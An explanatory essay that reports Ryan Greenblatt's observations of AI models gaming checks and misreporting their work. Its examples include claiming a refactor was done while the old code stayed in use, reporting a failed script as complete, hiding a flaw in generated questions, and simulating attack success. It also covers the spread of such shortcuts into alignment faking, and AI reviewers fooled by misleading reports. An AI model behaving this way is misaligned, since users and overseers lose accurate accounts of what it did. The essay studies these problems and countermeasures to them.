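In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that, in everyday work, AI systems often oversell what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. His impression was that their ability to make work look good was improving faster than their ability to do it well, especially where the work was hard to check.

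He drew mainly on his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once, so that the program could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the program behaved as before. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

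In another case, a model ran a script to set up some new computers and reported that the task was complete, even though the script's errors showed that it had failed. Greenblatt also had models build a set of questions that were supposed to need several steps of reasoning, but one of the intermediate answers appeared in the question itself. The model showed him a neat sample without mentioning the fault, then identified it at once when he asked if there were any problems.

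Cheating was more common on very hard tasks with no clear automatic score. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. For example, a model asked to break into a computer system in a security exercise might simulate part of the attack and report complete success. Greenblatt found that explicit rules about what counted as cheating often prevented the worst cases, but not milder exaggeration.

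He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He guesses that the models have picked up many separate habits that earned reward in training, not that they have a secret plan or set out to sabotage his work. He suspects this happened mostly because of poor grading on tasks that are hard to check. If a grader marks down visible failures but misses omissions, a model gets more reward by skipping a difficult part and not mentioning it. This would explain why the skipped parts tended to be difficult ones whose absence wasn't obvious.

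The explanation is plausible, but he couldn't test it without access to the training. He says it is often unclear whether a model is misbehaving or just isn't capable enough. Other people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was also less competent on loosely specified or hard-to-check tasks. He suggests that Anthropic may have trained its models more on hard-to-grade tasks, which could make them more useful on such tasks but also more likely to exploit the grader.

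The sample is also unusual because Greenblatt often gives models very large tasks to complete on their own, near the limit of their abilities. He expects these problems to be much rarer for someone who works closely with a model on ordinary programming, which fits METR's finding that passing code usually did its main job. We therefore can't estimate from his account how often a typical user is misled.

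Developers' own measurements are more favourable overall. Anthropic described its later model Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure it had. Greenblatt guesses that it is only somewhat better than Opus 4.6. He notes that on impossible tasks it still exploited the scoring about 20% of the time despite clear instructions not to, about as often as earlier models did. He also doubts that a fixed set of tests can show improvement, because these problems appear mostly at the edge of a model's abilities, which moves with each new model. His doubts are reasonable, but he hadn't used Mythos Preview in his own work, so he couldn't compare the two models himself.

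### Habits that spread beyond the training task

A model that learns to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task may do the same where no check exists. Wang and colleagues describe recent evidence that shortcuts learned on one kind of task can carry over to others. In their account, the model learns that satisfying the grader is different from doing the task, and sometimes easier. In some experiments, the shortcuts developed into more serious behaviour, such as hiding its intentions or only pretending to accept its training, and later safety training didn't always remove it.

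Greenblatt's observations fit the milder part of this account. He saw exaggeration and cheating in ordinary work, but no clear, deliberate lies from Anthropic's models. He worries that companies could make the problem harder to detect by selecting models that behave well in everyday use, because this also favours models that exploit the scoring only during training.

One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training saying that exploiting the score is acceptable in this exercise, so that a model rewarded for doing so is less likely to learn to do so in general. Greenblatt thinks the method might reduce the most serious risks, but says it hasn't removed the overselling he sees. It is also less effective if companies train on real users' requests. The model answered those requests without the added instruction, so developers would have to train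 it on answers it gave to a different prompt.

### Making the check cover more

Developers can extend a partial check to cover more faults. Of the faults in METR's first comparison, formatting errors are the easiest to add because programs already detect them. A program can also measure how much of the new code the tests run, but not whether they test anything important. A person or an AI judge has to assess whether documentation is clear and whether another programmer could maintain the code. METR suggests that the gap between test results and usable code may not last if AI judges can provide a useful reward for such qualities.

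But using an AI judge brings back the problems of graders. Greenblatt often had a second copy of a model review the first one's work. This worked reasonably well in simple cases, and better when the reviewer's instructions specified what kind of cheating to look for. But reviewers sometimes accepted misleading reports, even when their instructions had described the trick being concealed. Runs that cheated tended to accomplish less and look better, so a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress. Tailored instructions and reviews solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, and he doubts that a general method would have done as well. The reviewers' judgement also seemed to get worse when the system doing the work used regular reviews to decide what to do next.

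Automatically checked rewards close the gap more when a program can test more of the goal, and when it is harder to pass the test without meeting the goal. For a question with a short known answer, the check covers nearly all of the goal, and rewarding the model for stating its confidence accurately can also help readers judge individual answers. For code, tests cover the main function better than the rest of the goal. For research or strategy, a program may have nothing useful to test.

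Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear, for tasks about as difficult for future models as his were for current ones. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that experts themselves disagree about, where checking may not be much easier than doing. Swamy and colleagues' experiments with two-word summaries and hidden texts suggest a related limit, since training through a reward model stopped helping once checking was no longer easier than doing.
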